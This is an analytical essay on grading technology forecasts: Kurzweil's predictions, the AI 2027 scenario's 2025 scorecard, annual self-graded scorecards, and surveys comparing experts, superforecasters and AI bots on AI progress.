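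Even in a complete list, the number of predictions depends on how the grader divides up the sentences. Armstrong counted 172 predictions in the book, 25 more than Kurzweil did. In one passage, Kurzweil expected "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel but thought local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for the passage even though its only surprising claim was wrong.

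Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score. If three claims depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, the forecaster gets four misses for one mistake. A commenter on Armstrong's results imagined someone making 1,000 predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, nearly all of which would succeed or fail together. A long list of related predictions can therefore provide much less evidence about a forecaster than the same number of independent ones.

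Some claims don't belong on the list of predictions to grade. In a 2012 paper on AI predictions, Armstrong and Sotala quote the claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were easy to copy and cheap to run. Nobody can grade that claim as true or false until somebody builds such an AI.

The grader also needs the exact words, since people remember predictions differently once they know the outcome. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth showed this in the 1970s using President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Before the trips, they asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao, and later asked them to recall their answers. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

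### Deciding what counts as true

In 2020, Armstrong organised a second round of grading, for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019. His instructions, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, cover several decisions on which graders would otherwise differ. A prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018" would count as false or weakly false, but one "around 2018" would count as true or weakly true. Volunteers had to judge the world as it was in 2019, ignoring any changes since then due to Covid-19. They also had to ignore how easy a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true.

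Kurzweil graded himself more leniently. He argued that he had made his predictions for whole decades, so he counted some as essentially correct if they were only a few years away. He also interpreted his own words generously. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small iPods on their sleeves. It seems fair to call a smartphone a personal computer, but a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in clothing.

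Vague wording can also make a weak prediction sound strong. Kurzweil wrote that there would be displays projecting images directly onto the eyes. When a critic called this false, he replied that he had never said such displays would be common, and that a few military units used them. He was right about the wording, but most readers in the 1990s probably imagined wider use.

### Choosing graders and checking whether they agree

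Armstrong's nine volunteers used a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group of volunteers, from a website called Youtopia, graded the predictions more harshly:

| Graders | True or mostly true | In between | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |

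(For Kurzweil, "in between" means partially correct.) The volunteers had no reputation at stake, but they weren't necessarily right. One commenter noted that they might not know about the newest technology, while Kurzweil might think it more widespread than it was, and suggested showing them his arguments to see how many changed their minds. Still, the two volunteer groups' scores were only 12 points apart, while Kurzweil's score for himself was 44 points above the higher of the two. A gap that large is hard to explain unless he graded himself too generously.

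Disagreement between graders can also show which predictions were too vague. For the 2019 round, *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores* gives the average verdict and the standard deviation for each of 105 predictions. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation is 0 if everyone agrees and 2 if half the graders choose "true" and half "false". The standard deviations averaged 0.97, so the 34 volunteers agreed only moderately. They were unanimous on five predictions, all of which they marked false. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about whether a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue", which depends on which students one has in mind.

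### Comparing the result with an easy baseline

About half of the verdicts on the 2019 predictions were "false" and about an eighth were "true". This record seems poor, but we can't judge how poor without knowing how well other people would have done.

Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was far better than chance for the 2009 predictions, because they were so specific. When a reader asked how he had calculated chance, he said it was a subjective impression and there was no decent way to work out a base rate. A crude baseline is someone who answers "no" to everything. For Kurzweil's 2009 predictions, that person would have been right 46 per cent of the time according to the nine volunteers, slightly more often than Kurzweil, but would have missed every new technology that did arrive. The percentage of correct answers therefore can't be the only test.

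High scores need the same scrutiny. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100 per cent, but attributes it mainly to Caplan's making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made bad ones.

A better baseline would account for how hard each prediction was, but graders can't easily judge that afterwards. In another of Fischhoff's experiments, people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff first told some of them how the war had ended, but he gave different groups different endings. These groups gave a higher probability to the outcome they had been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. This hindsight bias makes a successful prediction look more obvious than it was.

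The way to avoid this problem is to collect other people's opinions before the outcome is known. One commenter proposed asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agreed with and comparing the results ten years later. Another had done something similar by accident when they read the book at school and marked in the margins which predictions seemed right. A third pointed out that this would still underrate Kurzweil a little, because thinking of a prediction is harder than agreeing with it.

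### How the AI 2027 scenario did in 2025

*AI 2027*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, AI takes over all coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. Two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded the part about 2025 in the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

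For the numerical predictions, they estimated a pace multiplier, which is 1 if progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 if it was half as fast. Suppose a scenario predicts that a measure will rise steadily from 10 to 30 over a year, but it actually reaches 20. The measure took twelve months to reach the level predicted for month six, so the multiplier is 0.5.

They concluded that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The parts varied a lot:

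| Prediction | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best SWE-bench score was 72 per cent at the start, so models gained only 2.5 of the expected 13 points. But the test is a poor guide to overall progress against the scenario, because revenue was ahead of the scenario at the same time.

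#### How to average the predictions

Seven of the scenario's 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first and then across the categories, so that computing power would count only once. That gives 58 to 66 per cent, depending on the type of average.

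If the predictions about computing power averaged exactly 100 per cent, the other eight must have averaged 53 per cent to give an overall mean of 75. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the lower figure because they are mainly uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, not how much companies will buy. That is sensible, and choosing the less flattering figure counts in their favour. But a company planning data centres could reasonably prefer the other average.

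The choice matters because Lifland and Kokotajlo use the multiplier to shift the scenario's later dates. The scenario's run from automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65 per cent of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, which means late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84 per cent, it would last from about May 2027 to July 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo then pushed their own dates back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expect slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers.

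#### Two trajectories for the time horizon

The grade a prediction gets can depend heavily on how the grader interprets it. For example, METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace by one comparison and 0.66 times by another.

The higher figure uses a typical trajectory from the group's April 2025 forecasting model, chosen from those in which AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. The lower one uses the curve on the group's original graph, which contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that a prediction from their newer model would have given a result between the two.

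The right comparison depends on what is being graded. The fair grade for what the group told the public is 0.66, because a reader in 2025 who relied on the graph got a forecast that was much too fast. The 1.04 figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to trust the April model. A rule of grading the exact published version would have settled the choice in advance, but it would have penalised the model for a drawing mistake.

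#### A multiplier of 17 per cent

The lowest score, 17 per cent, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research, which forecasters call uplift. A writer at the newsletter Second Thoughts took this to mean that uplift was 17 per cent of what the group had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that most of the shortfall came from the starting point. When the group wrote the scenario, METR hadn't yet published its trial in which AI slowed developers down, and the group later lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025.

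For example, suppose forecasters think AI makes research 1.25 times as fast today and predict 1.5 times by the end of the year. Later they decide that the true figures were 1.1 and 1.3. From the revised starting point, uplift rose by 0.2, which is 80 per cent of the predicted rise of 0.25. But from the original 1.25, it rose by only 0.05, or 20 per cent of the predicted rise.

Lifland replied too, but described the pace as "17% slower" than predicted, which would mean a multiplier of 0.83. That was probably a slip, since he also called the number very low. Either way, the grade depends on two guesses by the forecasters being graded. Kokotajlo thinks the grade arguably makes the scenario look worse than it deserves, and more optimistic guesses would have been just as hard to check.

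#### Why the prose did better

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. In the scenario, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants that could order food, but few people used them. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with an animation of it booking a trip, and the product struggled to win users. The scenario also had coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that this wasn't especially common, but think the spirit of the prediction was right because people were letting agents work more independently.

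The good marks for the written predictions are compatible with quantitative progress at 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Nine months at that pace covers about six months of the scenario, so the real world at the end of 2025 should have looked like the scenario's early autumn. A description of agents as "impressive in theory" but unreliable that is right for December would usually be right for October too.

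Some of the scenario's prose also describes things that were already true when it was published. In one passage, OpenBrain writes a document of goals and rules for its model and trains the model to follow it. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that this was already happening and call it an easy prediction. Such passages make a scenario more believable, but a grader should leave them out of the score.

Readers objected to several of the other verdicts:

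- The story's Agent-1, which OpenBrain finishes in late 2025, needed an 80 per cent time horizon of between a week and a month of work according to the group's own graph, one reader said. No such model seemed to exist, so the reader asked how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct.
- The scenario has companies updating their models "frequently". A reader who had imagined weekly or even daily retraining gave this a B or B minus. Kokotajlo answered that the story doesn't reach that kind of continual learning until early 2027.
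- The graders called AI's ability to help make biological weapons "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their official risk levels. A reader replied that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for the higher level, and that the studies behind these decisions mostly tested beginners.
- A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* said that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended, until something goes badly wrong.

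The objection about Agent-1 seems the most serious. If a passage describes what a particular system can do, a grader should first check whether a system of that kind exists. Otherwise the scenario can get full marks because a weaker model does a few of the same things.

#### Later checks

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's earlier review of the scenario, found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, and described them as late by weeks rather than months. But August was four months after the scenario's publication, and taking five months to cover four months of the story is a pace of 80 per cent, which becomes a sizeable delay if it continues for years. The outsider also used a revised version of a benchmark named in the scenario, and when a reader pointed this out, acknowledged it but argued that the two versions were interchangeable. Graders often make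 substitutions like this because tests change quickly.

Later in 2026, Lifland told Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario's predictions and that company valuations, which had been growing at 44 per cent of the predicted pace, were about on trend. In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier and reported somewhat more confidence in them. By November, Lifland and his colleagues were again forecasting that AI would automate AI research in 2027.

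One reader at Second Thoughts doubted that any of these grades help much in judging the scenario's most important claim. The reader sees the scenario as two stories, in which progress continues fairly normally until early 2027 and AI then suddenly takes over most office work. Someone could get 2025 exactly right and still be wrong about the sudden change. Lifland expects plenty of useful evidence before that change, but agrees that the evidence may not be obvious. The grading is therefore better evidence about the group's ability to predict benchmarks and revenue than about whether superintelligence will follow.

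### Scorecards that authors keep every year

People can grade themselves more convincingly if they do it on a fixed schedule. Benaich and his team end each State of AI Report with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and mark them as hits, partials or misses in the next edition. The cumulative scorecard in the State of AI Report (2026) covers 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if a partial counts as half a hit.

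The latest batch had two hits, five partials and three misses. It scores 20 per cent if only hits count and 45 per cent if partials get half marks, and would score 70 per cent if partials got full marks. With only ten predictions that year, the result depends mostly on what "partial" means, and the team advises readers to be suspicious of that category.

The team publishes a reason for every verdict, so readers can see where it was strict and where it was generous. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this as a miss a year later, and kept that verdict even after chips became central to US export controls.

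Other verdicts in the full list, *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), are harder to defend. In 2023 the team predicted that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the main US singles chart or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The team marked this prediction correct because "Heart on My Sleeve" had "already" done it and another song had reached number 27 in Germany. But "Heart on My Sleeve" came out months before the prediction, and number 27 in Germany meets neither condition.

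The team also says that it never edits a prediction's original wording. Yet it predicted in 2023 that a large AI company would buy a chip company, and it notes that its next report broadened this to "acquires or builds". The team then marked the prediction as a hit, partly because OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly raising money for chips. Before Americans had voted in November 2026, it also gave a partial to a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway certain elections that year. This doesn't look dishonest, since the team published the evidence against its own grades, but an outside grader would probably have given a lower score.

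On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made predictions with dates attached about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), he writes that they have held up pretty well, though he was a little too optimistic overall. He has left the original text unchanged and added comments beside it.

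Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is correct if the event hasn't happened before that year, however wrong the forecaster was about when it would happen. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), written in the middle of the year, Brooks graded seven predictions early and left 19 open. Six were "no earlier than" predictions that he could mark as correct because progress had been slow. One of these was that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028. He now thinks they are much further away than that. The seventh was that private companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, and he concedes that he was too optimistic.

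Brooks thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036. His predictions were still useful in 2018, when many people expected these events much sooner, and they did better than the enthusiasts' dates. A probability for each year would have shown how much later than 2028 he expected the robots to be.

Brooks has also changed his standard for what counts. Companies had promised taxis that drive themselves, but Waymo's cars sometimes get help from remote staff. He therefore added a category called "hemming and hawing" for technologies that seem to have arrived but aren't what people had promised. He could use this category to excuse a failed prediction. In one case, however, he made his own prediction easier to prove wrong by agreeing that taxis with remote help would count towards driverless services in 50 big US cities.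 He still thinks services won't reach that many cities before 2028.

Graders can guard against shifting standards by writing down beforehand what would change a grade. *Situational Awareness* (2026), an outsider's scorecard for an essay of the same name that predicted AGI by 2027, does this for every verdict. After two years, it rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. If the grader later changes a verdict, readers can check whether the change follows the stated rule.

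### A mistake in a spreadsheet

Clerical errors can also make collections of predictions misleading. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper had used the wrong spreadsheet column to compare AI experts' and non-experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The paper had reported that the two groups' predictions looked just alike, which many readers would take as a sign that expertise doesn't help.

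The data had no column for whether a person was an expert. A column called "expert authority" recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction. The expert authority group included experts who relied on their intuition and non-experts who cited experts. AI researchers who gave an argument or a model went into the other group, with most of the non-experts. One group had 62 predictions and the other had 33, exactly the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper.

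Five people, including Brooks and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups because the data included several predictions by each of them and they hadn't always given reasons. These repeated entries made up only a little over a tenth of the data, so they weren't the main problem. Grace also found AI researchers among the supposed non-experts.

Armstrong then divided the predictions by who had made them:

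| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ quite a lot, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. AGI researchers look more like futurists than like other people in AI, perhaps because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The table gives only the dates that people predicted, so it doesn't show whether the experts were more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala had published their data, so Grace was able to find the mistake while using their spreadsheet for other work.

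## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

By December 2026, at least some of the forecasts in three large collections on AI could be checked against outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts in 2022 from 169 experts and superforecasters on 172 questions, many about threats to humanity. A public survey at the end of 2024 collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025. LEAP, whose scenario question caused the dispute over the 23 per cent, also has its first results.

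### Benchmark scores

The 2022 forecasters badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 tournament questions with known outcomes and gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
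| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A forecast of 2.3 per cent for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95, almost the worst possible. The experts were surprised too, but on average they had given these outcomes two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters had.

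The survey about 2025 went much better. AI Digest, a website about developments in AI, ran it from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and got 421 respondents, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* adds that several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have attracted some of their followers.

According to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, 73 per cent of respondents had worked on or studied AI, four fifths of them for five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters saw more than a 10 per cent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. These views are common among people who work on AI safety, so the survey doesn't show how well AI researchers in general can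 forecast.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

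The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, partly because two errors happened to cancel out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2 to about 24 per cent. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10 points too high.

Some of the error on Cybench came from the organisers, who gave respondents a starting score of 35 per cent without knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45 per cent for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45 per cent would have produced a forecast of 72 per cent and halved the error. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen people and thinks respondents also paid too little attention to the existing trend and expected companies to keep quiet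 about high hacking scores.

Forecasts of OSWorld scores are hard to grade because the benchmark's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Respondents had therefore forecast scores on a rather different test from the one models took at the end of the year.

LEAP's experts did worse on programming. In November and December 2025 they forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts of 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

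That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different ones between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 12 to 62 per cent. The forecast was still too low, because forecasters were asked for the best score any model would reach and should have allowed for some model getting lucky on such a small test.

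### Comparison with trend lines

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

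The comparison covers all 38 questions, including those on energy and weapons, so it doesn't show which method is best for forecasting AI. Predicting no change would have failed on the four AI outcomes in the table.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon look very much like a trend line. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panelists forecast the longest horizon at an 80 per cent success rate by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The year had 255 days left. If the horizon doubles every seven months (213 days), as in METR's original paper, the trend gives

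1.5 × 2^(255/213) ≈ 3.4 hours

The same calculation gives 5.8 hours with the 131-day doubling time METR found on its newer tasks. The experts' median matches the slower trend, though the comparison is rough because both doubling times are for the 50 per cent horizon.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for December and was close to the other two medians.

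Revenue forecasts show the same pattern. Respondents to the 2025 survey forecast the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given them figures that added up to $4.7 billion, compared with about $1.4 billion in autumn 2023. Growth by the same factor again, about 3.4, would give $15.8 billion, so the median was almost exactly what a simple extrapolation would have produced, whatever method respondents used.

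The starting figure was out of date because OpenAI's part of it came from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even from the corrected starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. About 80 per cent of these ranges contained the answer for the five benchmarks, but only 58 per cent did for revenue, so the revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

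### A prize problem that AI solved early

In August and September 2025, 277 of LEAP's experts estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by various dates. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median probabilities of 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a tenth said 95 per cent or more and another tenth said 10 per cent or less.

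One sceptical mathematician argued that olympiad problems are meant for gifted school students to solve in an afternoon, while people can spend whole careers on a Millennium problem without solving it. Optimists often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion.

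AI did solve that problem in September 2026, but it was OpenAI's. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents proved that the equations can break down, 88 hours after the effort began. AI then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that the work relied heavily on a strategy the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed.

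On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a solution to a second problem, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search, and according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

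An event that the median expert considered 60 per cent likely within 15 years had therefore happened within about one year. But under LEAP's rules, the forecasting question is still open. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

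Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed this rule. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025, so he gave that only 2 per cent. If the Clay Institute recognises one of the proofs by 2030 and LEAP's five specialists agree that AI's part was substantial, the Brier scores will be:

| Deadline | Outcome | Median expert | Score | Mayland | Score |
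|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| 2030 | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.36 |
| 2040 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |

The first row shows how poorly a score can measure what readers want to know. Someone who was 90 per cent sure in 2025 that AI would solve a Millennium problem within two years was right about AI, but would get a score of 0.81 if they had entered that number for 2027. The median expert's forecast of 10 per cent will get an excellent score, though most people would consider it much too low. Strictly, it was too high for the question as written, because the two-year wait meant that a solution would have had to appear within about four months of the survey. Many of the experts had probably overlooked that wait.

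In December 2024, 225 people in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* gave a 40 per cent chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, whenever that happened. A related question, from Metaculus (2024), requires an AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the median forecast for that was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

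### Who forecast best

Experts forecast AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, but across all fields, experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. Experts had no advantage on subjects such as green technology. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. They also overestimated, by more than superforecasters did, how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Specialists in both AI and green technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen. The experts' better scores on AI may therefore have come from general optimism about technology as much as from knowledge.

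In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected it later. Their average scores were −0.014 and 0.059 respectively, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The first group generally forecast higher benchmark scores, which helped on some questions and hurt on others, because the median forecast was too low on some benchmarks and too high on SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three staff members of the project, which expects fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most people expected, and worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they had expected too much progress.

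People can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that such AI is several decades away. An important difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

The survey therefore provides little evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project notes that because respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date was 2030, one might naively conclude that AI is on track for 2030. By the same reasoning, the other group's accuracy would put AI on track for a later date. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

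### AI forecasters

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus contest between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots' average score against the professionals, where zero is a tie, was −20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.3 in spring 2026 and −0.3 that summer. The last gap is much too small to distinguish from luck, but the four best individual forecasters were all people.

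The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 using the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares the newest AI models with answers that superforecasters gave in 2024. Good Judgment certifies superforecasters, so it has a stake in the result, but its point is reasonable. The objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus contest, in which the professionals take part every season.

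Both contests mix questions from many fields, so neither shows whether AI models are good at forecasting AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but writes that researchers still need to find out how quickly this success fades on other kinds of question. One kind is the conditional question, such as what would happen to employment if AI progress were rapid. Answers to these are hard to score, whether they come from people or AI models, because most of the conditions never occur.

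### From benchmarks to effects

The 2025 survey also asked about effects outside the tests, with mixed results. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Forecasters expected the share naming computers or advancing technology to rise from about 0.4 per cent to 2 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached only about 0.6 per cent. Some who gave the highest forecasts had expected public alarm about jobs.

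Other questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers from its models. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance of this for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for models' ability to act autonomously and 30 per cent for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The organisers counted all three as having happened. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50 per cent every time.

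The average improves from poor to quite good (0.14) without the question about weapons. After OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, AI Digest expected to leave that question unresolved. By the end of the year, the organisers had counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old description of a high risk. A fourth question, on persuasion, stayed unresolved because OpenAI had dropped the category. Lifland made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method. He had also entered forecasts, so he kept his place on the leaderboard anonymous.

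People who consider benchmarks good proxies for AI's effects can cite revenue as evidence. Scores rose about as fast as this very optimistic group expected, and customers spent nearly twice as much as it expected. Models that do well on one of the five benchmarks tend to do well on the others, even though the tests cover skills as different as mathematics and computer use. If one general ability explains this, it could well help with real jobs too.

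The opposing view is that tests are tidier than real work. RE-Bench, for example, was designed to track the automation of AI research, but actual projects can involve millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models are becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, except possibly on revenue.

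Revenue is an important exception, because people rarely pay for something useless. But it is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since sales can grow because more customers try a product, even if it helps each of them no more than before. The survey had no question about how much work AI did or how well, so its results can't show which of the two views is right.

Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who have forecast AI well did so mostly by taking trend lines for capabilities seriously, and that this method doesn't work for politics or culture. Nardo cites Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions held up while most of its political and cultural ones didn't. The poor forecasts of public concern fit this argument. Epoch AI offers a simpler explanation, that respondents had less good data on real-world effects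 to extrapolate from, and recommends collecting more.

### How much evidence this is

The 421 respondents don't provide 421 tests of whether people can forecast AI, because they all forecast the same year. The five benchmarks aren't five separate tests either, since one better model can raise the scores on all of them. If n outcomes all have a correlation of r with one another, their average carries about as much information as this number of independent outcomes:

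n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the forecasting errors on five benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7, the five provide as much evidence as 5/3.8, or about 1.3, independent benchmarks. The true correlation is unknown but unlikely to be near zero. The tournament's four AI outcomes are linked in the same way, because all depended on language models improving faster than people expected in 2022.

These results are also not enough to conclude that people became better at forecasting AI between 2022 and 2025. The survey attracted people who already expected fast progress, and they forecast only a year ahead, while the tournament's forecasts ran for two years or more.

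One good year is weak evidence of an individual's forecasting skill. Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but her time-horizon forecast for 2026 soon looked much too low.

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI research. Once the year ends, the organisers can score the answers and check whether the people who did well in 2025 did well again.
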